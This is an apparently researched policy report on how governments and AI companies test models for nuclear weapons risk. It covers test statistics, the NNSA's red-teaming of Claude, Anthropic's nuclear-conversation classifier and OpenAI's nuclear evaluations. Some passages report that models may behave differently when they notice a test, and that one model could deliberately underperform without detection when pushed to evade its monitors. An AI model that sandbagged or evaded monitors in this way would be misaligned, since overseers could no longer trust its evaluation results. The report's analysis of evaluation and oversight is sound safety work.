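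If testers adjust their prompts until the model does well on certain tasks and then report its score on those same tasks, the score will be too high. The International Network calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and keeping the other 20 to 30 percent for the final score, plus a handful for early experiments. A team with 50 tasks would then have 10 to 15 for its final score. To have 50 for the final score, it would need roughly 170 to 250 in total. The Network adds that these percentages are rules of thumb and that the absolute number of tasks matters more, but experts would have to write many tasks either way.

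A repeatable test can use different prompts for different models, because the aim is to find out what each can do and a prompt that suits one may work badly on another. The Network advises keeping the scoring the same and letting the prompts vary where the purpose requires it. A fair test of whether models could help with nuclear weapons might give each model the same number of expert hours and the same computing budget. The testers would then record every setting they tried, the model version, and whether its misuse protections were on. They also need to record which provider ran the model, because nominally the same model can have different capabilities when served by different providers. Even with the randomness setting at zero, answers can vary between runs.

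Models may also change their behaviour when something in a question suggests a test. A long series of warhead problems on an isolated government computer is a fairly strong clue. The Network wants evaluators to report when a model mentions that it is being tested, but a model could notice this without mentioning it.

### Grading the answers and reviewing their classification

A rubric sets out what an answer must contain to earn each grade. One usable criterion is "identifies the cause of the failure and proposes a test that would confirm it". Two experts could not apply "would help a proliferator" consistently, because they will have different proliferators in mind. Ideally, two experts grade each answer separately, without knowing which model wrote it, and the team reports how often they agree.

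An AI model can do some of the grading if the team checks the model's grades against human grades on a representative sample. This would save scarce expert time, but for secret material the grading model must run on a classified network. When an expert retires or changes jobs, a laboratory that has kept a set of answers with agreed grades can test whether the new grader is stricter than the old one.

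A classification reviewer then decides who may see each task and answer. Some may contain Restricted Data, including answers that a model produced from public sources. People with clearances see everything, while the company may see only the unclassified tasks or an overall score, so the two groups can reach different conclusions from the same results. If the model fails mainly on the unclassified tasks and succeeds on the classified ones, the company will think it safer than the government does.

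### Comparing one model with the next

Suppose a team has kept 50 tasks out of all tuning, and one model passes 10 of them while its successor passes 14. The rise in the pass rate from 20 to 28 percent could easily be luck, even though it looks like a 40 percent improvement in capability.

The standard error measures how much a result typically varies by chance. If *p* is the pass rate and *n* the number of tasks, then:

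standard error of a pass rate = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

This gives 5.7 percentage points for the older model and 6.3 for the newer one. If each model had faced its own random sample of tasks, the errors would be independent and would combine like this:

standard error of the gap = √(5.7² + 6.3²) ≈ 8.5 points

The 8-point gap is therefore slightly less than one standard error. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −9 to +25 points, so the successor could be somewhat worse or far better. If the two pass rates stayed the same, the team would need about 226 tasks for the gap to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for taking a difference seriously.

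However, the two models did the same tasks. Some tasks are hard for both models and some are easy for both, and an unlucky choice of hard tasks would lower both scores. A paired comparison removes this shared luck by looking only at the tasks on which the results changed. If the new model gains *g* tasks and loses *l*, then:

standard error of the gap = √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*

| What happened on the 50 tasks | Standard error of the gap | Gap divided by standard error |
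|---|---|---|
| Treated as two independent samples | 8.5 points | 0.9 |
| New model gained 9 tasks and lost 5 | 7.4 points | 1.1 |
| New model gained 4 tasks and lost none | 3.8 points | 2.1 |

The totals are 10 and 14 in every row, but the last row is much better evidence of progress. Even there, only four tasks changed, and if each change had been equally likely to be a gain or a loss, all four would have gone the same way one time in eight. The comparison also depends on consistent grading. If the first grader would have failed three of the 14 answers that the second grader passed, the gap would shrink from 8 points to 2.

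Pairing requires the result for each task. If the classification reviewer releases only the totals, a company cannot tell which row of the table applies.

The team also has to decide what to estimate. NIST distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Running the same 50 tasks many times gives a precise figure for accuracy on those tasks, but accuracy on the wider population remains uncertain because another 50 might have been harder. NIST found that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set without differing significantly on the wider population. For a nuclear assessment, the wider population usually matters more, because the problems a real engineer works on will not be the ones in the test set.

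Repeated runs also show how consistent a model is. In the results NIST analysed, models scored about 83 percent on average in two sets of reasoning problems, but were much more consistent on individual questions in one set than in the other. Consistency matters for misuse because a user can retry failed tasks. If a model always solves the same ten of 50 tasks, retrying the others doesn't help. A model with a one-in-five chance on every task also averages ten per run, but five tries at each task would solve about 34.

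A statistically significant change in results does not show how dangerous the change is. Four newly solved tasks might have little practical importance, or one of them might be the problem that has held up a weapons programme for years. The report should therefore describe what changed, in a classified version if necessary.

### From a test score to a route to a weapon

The people who assess reactors and inspect states have been trying to standardise such judgements for much longer than AI evaluators. The Generation IV International Forum, through which governments cooperate on advanced reactors, set up a working group on the problem in 2002. Its method, in the Generation IV International Forum's *Evaluation Methodology for Proliferation Resistance and Physical Protection* (2011), starts with a threat, such as a government that wants to divert material from its own reactor. Analysts then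 work out how the reactor's design and the inspections around it would respond. They express the result for each route to a weapon in six measures:

- technical difficulty
- cost
- time
- type of fissile material
- probability of detection
- how efficiently inspectors' resources are used to detect the activity

A separate set of three measures covers theft and sabotage by outsiders. The method allows rough ratings, from very low to very high, where precise numbers would be unrealistic. It also includes a formal process for questioning experts and a record of uncertainty at every stage.

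An AI test could plausibly change some of these ratings. A useful model might reduce technical difficulty, cost and time. Detection might become less likely if the project needed fewer people or less time, though inspectors can use AI too. The type of fissile material depends mostly on the reactor and its fuel, so a chatbot would have little direct effect on it.

But the method was built to compare reactors, and AI affects the people trying to misuse them. The National Academies' *Improving the Assessment of the Proliferation Risk of Nuclear Fuel Cycles* (2013) separates proliferation resistance, which concerns a fuel cycle's engineering, from proliferation risk, which also includes the chances that a particular country will choose a route and succeed. An AI result mostly bears on those chances, so an analyst would enter it in the description of the adversary and leave that of the reactor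 unchanged.

The IAEA's acquisition path analysis is closer to what is needed, because it looks at one state at a time. *Acquisition Path Analysis as a Collaborative Activity* (Nakao, Elgebaly and colleagues, 2014) describes the process. A team gathers information on the state's past, present and planned nuclear facilities, maps the technically plausible acquisition routes, assesses the state's ability to complete each step, and estimates how long each route would take. The IAEA then uses the routes to plan its inspections.

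Here is an invented example of how AI could change such an analysis. A state has two routes to weapons-usable material. Route A takes 40 months, with 6 for design and 34 for building and operation. Route B takes 44 months, with 24 for design and 20 for building and operation. Suppose analysts conclude from AI tests that design now takes a third less time. Route A then takes 38 months and Route B takes 36. Route B is now the faster route, so inspectors may want to look in different places.

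Analysts will rarely know that the saving is exactly a third. In this example, Route B becomes faster once AI saves more than about 22 percent of the design time, so the experts only need to judge whether the saving is above or below that level. That should be easier to agree on than an exact figure.

Converting a test score into months saved is the difficult part. A rise from 20 to 28 percent on a set of tasks does not determine how much time the actor would save on design. Experts have to judge how long the newly solved tasks would have taken the actor, and two panels may well disagree. The experts should record this conversion separately from the score, so that a later team can dispute it without repeating the test.

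The IAEA's experience suggests that written procedures help make an assessment repeatable but are not enough on their own. Nakao and colleagues reported difficulties in carrying out the analysis and proposed clearer forms and supporting software. Twelve years later, *PATHFINDER* (Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues, 2026) presented a software tool meant to make the agency's analyses more consistent. The tool applies goals for covering each route in a standard way, then gives the minimum frequency and intensity of inspection work needed to meet them. With a tool like this, an analyst could in principle change one estimate to account for AI and see how the results change.

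The IAEA's *Development of a Safeguards approach* describes routes to nuclear material suitable for a weapon but stops before weaponisation. An analysis based on these routes might therefore miss AI's largest effect in a state such as Iran in 2022, which needed far longer for weaponisation than for material. An intelligence agency would have to extend the routes to a finished weapon, using what it knows about the state's designers.

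### Money and facilities for testing

The NNSA has new funding for this work. TMF's *Modernizing National Emergency Response and Artificial Intelligence Security Infrastructure* describes a $28,372,000 project funded by the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government computer systems. The project began in December 2025. One part will provide infrastructure to build, deploy and test AI models for nuclear security. The other two parts use machine learning to map wildfires, which can threaten nuclear sites, and move a tool for assessing radiological emergencies to the cloud.

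The fund does not say how the money is divided between them. An even split would give the AI part about $9.5 million, but the actual share could be much more or less, and some of it will go towards AI that the NNSA builds for its own use. By the end of April 2026 the project had committed about $7.8 million, or 27 percent of the total.

The fund justified the project by saying that the NNSA's limited AI infrastructure "prevents rapid evaluation of models for nuclear security threats". Biden had wanted the agency to try to develop rapid, systematic testing by February 2025, ten months before the project began. The agency could evidently test some models, including Claude, but it still lacked the equipment to do so quickly.

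*Artificial Intelligence for (AI) Nuclear Security* (Baweja, Jain and Evans, 2025), a report published by Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), proposes an AI testbed that would evaluate products such as cameras, video analysis and access control in a standard way. Its users would include foreign partners, reactor companies and regulators. The report draws on consultations with 15 experts from national laboratories about what the NNSA's Office of International Nuclear Security, which helps other countries protect nuclear sites, should do about AI. The testbed would serve a different purpose from assessing whether AI could help an adversary with nuclear weapons, and the proposal mentions only in passing the risk that adversaries might use such systems.

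The experts' experience with a site for testing cameras applies to assessing language models, though the site itself is not much use for finding out whether a model can help with weaponisation. One of them had tested commercial video systems against simulated intrusions and found that comparing them meaningfully takes careful methods for measuring detections and false alarms. Others wanted the office to develop methods that partners could use themselves, instead of testing large numbers of products. The NNSA might similarly give AI companies an unclassified version of its procedure with harmless practice tasks.

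### Why results expire

A test result applies to one model, with particular tools and settings, on a particular date. Leading companies release new models several times a year, so a report can be out of date before an official reads it. A newer model may solve tasks the old one failed, and its protections against misuse may be stronger or weaker.

A result can become outdated even if the model stays the same. Someone may connect the model to better software tools or find better ways to prompt it. If the model is open-weight, anyone can train it further, and the developer cannot recall the copies. The baseline also changes as older models become free and widely available.

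A test also becomes less useful over time. Models eventually pass nearly every task, so the scores no longer distinguish between them. Questions can also leak into training data, letting a model recall the answers. In July 2026, NIST started a programme that tests models on data their developers have not seen, though it began with models that interpret images and has no nuclear component (PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*). Classified questions should be less likely to leak if testers keep them on government computers. If testers send unclassified questions to a company's servers, the company may have a record of them.

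New tasks solve the leak problem but make it harder to compare results over time. If the successor scores lower on a new set, the model may be worse or the tasks may be harder. The usual remedy is to keep some old tasks in each new set and to run an old model on the new tasks. An open-weight model works especially well as the old model because the NNSA can store a copy and run it indefinitely, whereas a company may withdraw its older models.

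The reports proposed in the ATOMIC Act would need this continuity. According to KDXU's *Maloy Introduces Bill Targeting AI-Related Nuclear Risks*, the bill would require the Department of Energy to identify trends as well as capabilities and risks in its first report to Congress, followed by yearly updates. Seven yearly reports based on unrelated tests would not reveal a trend. A yearly schedule is also slow for a warning system, so the department should test each major model as it appears and use the annual report to compare them. With each result, the department should record the model version, the tools it had, and the changes that would require a new test, such as further training or access to new software.

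## What did the US government's tests of Claude produce?

The NNSA's work with Anthropic, which makes Claude, is the best-documented case of a government testing an AI model for nuclear risk. It produced test results, which neither side has published, and an AI classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into concerning and benign. The figures Anthropic published for the classifier in August 2025 are encouraging, but they come from a few hundred invented prompts, too few to show how many false alarms it would raise among real users. It is unclear whether the NNSA continued testing Claude after President Trump ordered federal agencies in February 2026 to stop using it.

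### Red-teaming in a top-secret environment

NNSA staff started red-teaming Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 to see whether people could use it to develop nuclear weapons. Axios, which broke the story that November, reported that they worked in a top-secret environment and that Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Anthropic prepared the model for government use through an existing partnership with Amazon Web Services. Claude 3 Sonnet was the middle of Anthropic's three model sizes at the time, so the first results may have understated what the company's best model could do. The testers later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out in June 2024.

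Anthropic's announcement of the classifier dates the start of the partnership to April 2024. But the system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, a safety document Anthropic published with those models in May 2025, dates the formal partnership from February 2024. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April.

The pilot was due to run through February 2025, a month after President Trump took office, and Axios asked whether the partnership would survive the change of president. It continued at least until August 2025, when Anthropic said it was still working with the NNSA on evaluations. Anthropic also described the partnership as current in the system card, but it did not list the models the agency had tested. Public accounts identify only Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both of which are now far behind the frontier.

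### What neither side has published

Anthropic declined to tell Axios what the pilot had found, and wrote in the system card that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. To protect sensitive information, the NNSA gives Anthropic "only high-level metrics and guidance". Anthropic also said it ran no nuclear or radiological evaluations of its own, so its view of Claude's nuclear risk in 2025 relied on what the NNSA shared.

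Neither side has published any of the following:

- which stages of a weapons programme the tasks covered, and how many tasks there were
- whether Claude gave useful help with any of them
- whether the testers had a version of Claude without its misuse protections, or one with further training
- how much better Claude 3.5 Sonnet did than Claude 3 Sonnet
- how people did on the same tasks without Claude, if anyone tried that

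The system card gives much more detail about biological weapons. Anthropic had groups of eight to ten people spend up to two days drafting a plan to acquire such a weapon. Those with only basic internet resources scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable. Readers can object that the groups were small or the thresholds arbitrary, but they can't assess the nuclear tests this way because Anthropic doesn't give comparable details about them.

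The NNSA may have found something alarming, but it could equally have found little and wanted monitoring in place before models improved. The classifier is consistent with either possibility. So is Anthropic's stated reason, which is that it wants to keep watch on what models can provide as they become more capable.

### From secret tests to a list of warning signs

After a year of red-teaming, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators. These are features that help distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed Anthropic's staff to read it, but the list is not public.

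Anthropic used the list to build the classifier, which it compares to a spam filter. The classifier labels conversations as they happen. It does not measure whether Claude's answer was correct or whether the user could have found it in a library, so a flagged conversation is not evidence of uplift.

The NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on synthetic prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples that the NNSA supplied. Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose staff checked whether each label was right. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two sides repeated the process. Anthropic wrote of "hundreds" of prompts, while FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* put the number at more than 300.

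Anthropic did not say whether it kept some prompts out of this tuning for the final test. If it used them all for tuning, the score is probably too high. The prompts were also based on the NNSA's examples, so they resembled the conversations that the agency already had in mind, and a real proliferator might write quite differently.

### What the test figures can bear

Anthropic reported that the classifier detected 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. It therefore missed 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* initially reported these misses as false alarms, but later corrected the story. The difference matters because a miss leaves a possible proliferator undetected, while a false alarm puts a student or an engineer under suspicion.

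Anthropic did not say how many of the prompts were benign, but the percentages are enough for an estimate. If misses were the only errors, then:

share of prompts that were concerning = overall error rate / miss rate = 3.8 / 5.2 ≈ 73 percent

The caption to Anthropic's chart of the results supports the assumption, since it describes the classifier as correct on all the benign exchanges and almost 95 percent of the concerning ones. A set of 300 prompts would then contain about 219 concerning prompts and 81 benign ones. Because prompts come in whole numbers, the smallest set of more than 300 that fits all the published percentages has between 312 and 319 prompts. In a set of that size, the classifier would have missed 12 concerning prompts, and between 79 and 90 would have been benign. These estimates assume that FedScoop's number refers to the same test as Anthropic's percentages.

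So "zero false positives" probably means none in about 80. To see how much that proves, let *f* be the classifier's true false-alarm rate on prompts like these. The chance that it gets through 80 benign prompts without a false alarm is (1 − *f*)<sup>80</sup>. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the result does not rule out at the usual 95 percent level:

*f* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/80</sup> ≈ 3.7 percent

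The true false-alarm rate could be far lower, even close to zero, but the test was too small to distinguish a classifier that never raises a false alarm from one that flags one in thirty benign conversations.

The detection rate is more certain because the test included a larger number of concerning prompts. The classifier missed 12 of about 231, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 91 to 97 percent. It clearly recognises most prompts of the kind in the test.

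The overall accuracy of 96.2 percent is the least useful of the three figures, though Anthropic put it at the top of its announcement, rounded to 96 percent. It depends on the mix of prompts. Nearly three quarters of the test prompts were concerning, so a program that labelled every prompt as concerning would have scored 73 percent. Almost all of Claude's users are harmless, so a program that never flagged any of them would be right more than 99 percent of the time.

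That rarity is also why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose people have a million conversations with Claude about nuclear subjects and 100 of them are truly concerning. (Both numbers are invented.) The classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. The number of harmless conversations it flagged along with them would depend on a rate that the test hardly constrains:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of all flags that are truly concerning |
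|---|---|---|
| 3.7 percent (the upper bound) | about 37,000 | about 1 in 390 |
| 0.1 percent | about 1,000 | about 1 in 12 |
| 0.01 percent | about 100 | about half |

All three rows are compatible with the published test. In the first row, the flags would be nearly useless without some other way to sort them, while in the last, human reviewers could manage the list. To show with 95 percent confidence that the false-positive rate is below 0.1 percent, Anthropic would need about 3,000 benign prompts without a single false alarm. For 0.01 percent, it would need about 30,000. A language model could easily generate that many. Checking all the labels would be a lot of work for NNSA experts, but they could check a sample or concentrate on the prompts whose classification was least certain.

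Anthropic said the result suggested that the classifier "would not flag legitimate educational, medical, or research discussions as concerning". Eighty prompts are too few to support such a broad claim, and the company's experience with real users soon contradicted part of it.

The classifier's 5.2 percent miss rate may overstate the chance that a serious weapons project would go undetected, because such a project would need many conversations. If misses were independent, the classifier would miss two conversations in a row only about once in 370 times. But misses are unlikely to be independent, since a person whose way of writing gets past the classifier once will probably get past it again.

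### Early use on real conversations

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other monitoring. Anthropic did not give the percentage. If, for example, it ran the classifier on a random 10 percent of conversations, the classifier could have caught only about 10 percent of the concerning ones, even if it flagged every one it checked.

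Anthropic said that the classifier performed well on real traffic, which it called "more complex and surprising" than the synthetic prompts. It gave two examples but no counts. In the first, events in the Middle East had put nuclear weapons in the news, and the classifier wrongly flagged conversations that were only about the news. A second tool, called hierarchical summarisation, then reviewed groups of flagged conversations together and, with the extra context, correctly identified these as harmless.

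The false alarms came in a burst because a single news event led many people to ask Claude similar questions. A false-alarm rate averaged over a quiet month would be a poor guide to reviewers' workload during a war, which is also when a government would most want to know about a real attempt. The second tool helps, and it might well make the false alarms in the middle row of the table manageable. If it cleared 95 percent of 1,000 false alarms and kept all 95 real alarms, only 50 false alarms would remain. Anthropic did not report how often the tool clears conversations that were correctly flagged.

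In the second example, the classifier successfully flagged deliberately concerning prompts from some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who were testing Claude as part of their routine work and did not know that the classifier was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test in one respect, because the red-teamers did not write their prompts with the classifier in mind. But they were professionals simulating misuse, and Anthropic did not report catching any real misusers.

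It also could not measure how many real misusers the classifier had missed. The NNSA knew the right label for every prompt in the synthetic test, but in real traffic someone has to read the unflagged conversations to find the ones the classifier missed. In the invented example above, the classifier would miss about five concerning conversations in a million, so a reviewer reading unflagged conversations at random would have to read about 200,000 to find one.

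### Could the testers have missed something?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, raised a more basic objection in WIRED. If nobody trained Claude on sensitive nuclear data, she argued, the NNSA's results cannot show whether its probing was thorough, because careful and careless testing would both find nothing.

Her premise is probably right, since companies train their models mostly on public text, which is not supposed to contain Restricted Data. The objection is strongest against anyone who treats a test that found nothing sensitive as proof that the NNSA asked the right questions. It also applies to later models. If a newer Claude had picked up something sensitive, from a leak or by reasoning from public sources, prompts that had never revealed a secret might not reveal this one.

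Even if Claude had no sensitive knowledge to give, the tests could still have been a fair measure of risk at the time. A proliferator would not have got any such knowledge from it either, so the agency would have been right to find little. A model may also help with weapons work without knowing any secrets, by combining public documents or correcting a calculation, and the testers could have observed that directly. The findings are secret, so outsiders cannot know whether they did.

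Anthropic's published case for the classifier partly answers Khlaaf. The company presents the classifier as a way to watch for misuse as models improve, which can be useful even if today's models know little. The quality of the indicators depends mainly on how well the NNSA understands weapons development, and much less on what Claude said in the tests. When the pilot became public, Wendin Smith of the NNSA similarly based the case on her agency's expertise, which she called "uniquely situated to support this type of evaluation". That expertise is a good reason to trust the agency's judgement of which questions are worrying, but it does not show that the testers asked Claude enough of them.

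The NNSA could check this with a positive control, a test in which the right answer is known to be present. It would train a copy of a model on harmless, invented technical facts written like real ones, then ask red-teamers who had not seen the facts to extract them. If they recovered 45 out of 50, finding little dangerous information in the ordinary model would be good evidence that it contained little, but it would be weak evidence if they recovered only ten. The agency may have already done something similar, since Biden's memorandum called for tests of fine-tuned models where appropriate, but neither the NNSA nor Anthropic has described such a check.

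### Did the work continue in 2026?

The public record does not establish what the US government's tests of Claude produced. On 27 February 2026, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with six months to phase it out for agencies "like the Department of War". Anthropic had refused to let users deploy Claude for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the Defense Department would not accept those limits, Fortune (2026) reported. The order was unrelated to the nuclear testing of Claude. On 4 March the department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars the department and its contractors from using Claude in their operations, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Labels AI Company Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

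The NNSA belongs to the Department of Energy, so the designation did not apply to it directly, but Trump's order did. Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) noted that, beyond the red-teaming, Claude was available throughout the department's Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons and employs nearly 10,000 people. In early March, an NNSA spokesperson told Salem (2026), in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*, that the department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology", but did not say whether the tests had stopped. This appears to be the agency's latest public statement on the matter.

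Officials could have read the order as either allowing or barring these tests. Testing a model for dangers is not "use" in the ordinary sense, and a government that distrusts a company has more reason to examine its products. But Trump also wrote that the government would not do business with Anthropic again, and red-teaming Claude on classified computers requires the company's cooperation. A cautious official would probably have waited for permission.

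The intelligence agencies continued some joint testing with Anthropic despite the dispute. In June, a US official told the Associated Press that the agencies had tested the company's Mythos model on highly secure government computer systems, where it identified vulnerabilities within hours (*Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, 2026). This is only weak evidence about the nuclear work, because the agencies were using Mythos to find weaknesses in their own defences, which gave them an immediate reason to keep it. Even so, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 later that month because of the dispute (DiMolfetta, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, 2026).

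Also in June, Trump rescinded the memorandum that had made the NNSA responsible for these tests. The agency then had no public duty to test Claude and no clear permission to use it. In August, Representative Maloy said that people in government "are evaluating" nuclear risks but did not name any company, so they could have been testing OpenAI's or Google's models instead.

Anthropic can keep running the classifier without the government's help, since it already has the indicators and the software, but it would need help to keep the classifier up to date. New models will be able to discuss problems that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could not, and only people with classified knowledge of the subject can say which of those problems belong on the list of indicators. Losing the tests would matter more. In May 2025 Anthropic was relying on the NNSA for all its nuclear evaluations, so if the agency has stopped,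 the company has had to start its own or release its models without any.

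## What can AI companies test without classified information?

AI companies can test what a model knows about published nuclear science, ask outside experts how useful the model is, and check whether it refuses dangerous requests. They can't compare its answers with the weapons laboratories' classified knowledge, so they learn least about weaponisation. OpenAI published scores on two sets of nuclear questions in 2024 and 2025. The companies' safety policies are much vaguer about nuclear weapons than about biological ones, and none of the four companies compared below sets a separate nuclear threshold.

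### OpenAI's question sets

OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports results on two sets of multiple-choice questions. The general set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, mostly on subjects relevant to nonproliferation, such as detection, reactor physics and enrichment. The expert set has 87 harder questions that require calculation, tacit knowledge, or connections between fields. Jake Hecla, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote both sets.

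The o1 model, which reasons at length before it answers, scored 70 percent on the expert set. In February 2025, deep research, an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, scored 74 percent, according to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card*. OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* reports that deep research scored 77 percent on the general set, 3 points above o1. The o1 model scored 20 points above the older GPT-4o, which implies scores of about 74 percent for o1 and 54 percent for GPT-4o.

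The jump from GPT-4o to o1 amounts to about 44 questions, too many to put down to luck. The difference between o1 and deep research on the expert set is only three questions, 61 right answers against 64. The standard error of o1's score is larger than that:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 87) ≈ 4.9 points

The result is therefore weak evidence that deep research knew more than o1, even though deep research could look things up. OpenAI says the questions cannot be found online, so the models probably had not memorised the answers.

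Most of the expert set covers subjects other than building a nuclear weapon, mainly radioactive sources, dirty bombs and sabotage. Of the ten topics OpenAI lists (it counts them as nine), only enrichment and improvised nuclear devices concern making the material or the weapon. If Hecla spread his questions evenly, those two topics would account for about 17 of the 87. o1 scored 70 percent, and its 26 wrong answers could have included all 17. OpenAI did not publish scores by topic.

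### Nine experts and 42 conversations

OpenAI recruited nine nuclear and radiological specialists with government or industry experience to talk to a version of o1 that it had not trained to refuse dangerous requests. It gave them a 20-question quiz to check that they understood its four risk levels (low, medium, high and critical). In the final count, 32 of the 42 conversations were low risk and 10 were medium.

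In biology, OpenAI gave a medium rating to a model that could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. If the nuclear specialists used "medium" in the same way, they found that kind of help in almost a quarter of their conversations. OpenAI still rated o1 as low risk overall because the released version refused every prompt that had led to a medium or high rating. That rating would not hold for a user who got past the refusals.

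OpenAI sent the four conversations initially rated high to other experts, who lowered all four ratings. OpenAI describes no such review of conversations initially rated low or medium, so second opinions could make the results look safer but not more dangerous.

OpenAI concluded that o1, with its protections in place, "cannot meaningfully assist" in developing nuclear or radiological weapons, and later reached the same conclusion about deep research and GPT-4.5. Each time, it added that it had used no classified information or Restricted Data, that this limited its ability to assess some steps, and that a comprehensive evaluation would need the Department of Energy. For deep research and GPT-4.5, it pointed out that fissile material and the equipment to make it are tightly controlled, expensive and hard to conceal. This is a good reason to think the risk is low, but it would be just as true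 if the models had answered every test question correctly.

### What a score shows

Without human scores for comparison, it is hard to tell how good a score of 70 percent on the nuclear sets is. It might beat most nuclear engineers, or it might be lower than a good graduate student's score. OpenAI gave human scores for some of its biology tests but not for the nuclear sets. On one multiple-choice biology set about tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, the median expert scored 57 percent, a consensus of experts scored 80 percent, and o1 scored between the two.

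Some of the right answers will also be guesses. OpenAI does not give the number of options per question, but suppose there were four. A model that knows a share *k* of the answers and guesses the rest would score:

score = *k* + (1 − *k*)/4

A score of 70 percent would then mean that the model knew 60 percent of the answers.

Choosing the right answer from a list is also easier than producing one, and a proliferator trying to explain a failed experiment would have no list to choose from. GPT-4.5 scored 72 percent on the multiple-choice biology set, but only 18 percent on another set that asked it to explain in its own words how to fix a faulty laboratory procedure. The median expert scored 42 percent on the second set. The two sets asked different questions, so the format may not explain the whole gap. But OpenAI converted the second set from multiple choice because it considered open-ended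 questions harder and more realistic. It did not report an open-ended version of the nuclear sets.

A low score is more informative than a high one. A model that fails exam questions about enrichment is unlikely to be much help to anyone enriching uranium, but one that passes may still be useless in practice, or no better than a textbook. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a policy it published in May 2026, says that some tests can help rule out a dangerous level of ability, but that passing them doesn't prove a model has reached it. By early 2025, OpenAI's models were already scoring too well on its nuclear questions for the results to rule out much.

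Low scores are reassuring only if the model is performing as well as it can, and this has become harder to check. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, its most capable widely released model, could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected when OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors. OpenAI did not find that Astra does this without that pressure. But a multiple-choice exam would be easy to fail on purpose, since a model need only choose a wrong answer.

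### How company policies treat nuclear risk

A threshold is a level of ability at which a company promises to act, usually by strengthening its misuse protections before releasing the model. In the beta version of the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats as a single category.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) separated nuclear and radiological threats from biological and chemical ones. Biological and chemical weapons remained a "Tracked Category", so OpenAI measures models' abilities in this area for each release the policy covers, and will not release a model that reaches the "High" threshold without sufficient protections. Nuclear and radiological threats became a "Research Category". OpenAI did not commit to testing every new model for these, but promised to develop threat models and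 tests and to publish summaries of its findings where feasible. If it found a dangerous ability, it would strengthen its protections in consultation with the US government.

In OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company explained that research categories could cause severe harm but do not yet meet its criteria for tracking. To qualify, a risk must be all of the following:

- plausible
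- measurable
- severe
- new, compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021
- either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy

OpenAI did not say which of these criteria nuclear risk fails. It can hardly be severity and is most likely measurability, since OpenAI wrote in its 2026 framework that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". If so, OpenAI watches nuclear risk less closely because it is hard to measure, and that is not evidence that the risk is small. There is a case for this approach, because a company that sets a threshold it can't measure will end up ignoring it or applying it arbitrarily. But OpenAI could have used the 309 questions and the panel of specialists it already had to get a rough warning that a new model needed a closer look.

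OpenAI's definition of the nuclear category covers models that could enable or significantly speed up a nuclear threat "while remaining undetected". On a natural reading, this leaves out a state that openly uses AI to improve its arsenal.

The *Frontier Governance Framework* puts nuclear weapons back into a combined CBRN category. OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union, and OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach. The newer policy counts harm as severe if one incident causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses, a much lower bar than the Preparedness Framework's thousands of deaths and grave injuries or hundreds of billions of dollars in losses. A dirty bomb could quite easily meet the lower bar.

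But the capability tiers in OpenAI's newer policy are mostly about biology. Tier 1 covers models that add little to public information or give experts minor help. A model reaches Tier 2 if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats. It reaches Tier 3 if it helps an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat (OpenAI's example is a biological agent) or if it can produce a biological threat without human intervention. A model that saved a government six months of nuclear weaponisation work would not clearly belong in any tier.

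Other companies have mostly used a single threshold for all CBRN weapons or left nuclear weapons out. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) applied a threshold called CBRN-3, the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific or technical training obtain, produce or deploy CBRN weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy behind this threshold. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (revised September 2025) also has one CBRN threshold. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (February 2025) covers chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks but not nuclear weapons.

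| Policy | Treatment of nuclear risk | Whom the threshold or definition concerns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Researched, with no threshold that would delay a release | Anyone who could stay undetected |
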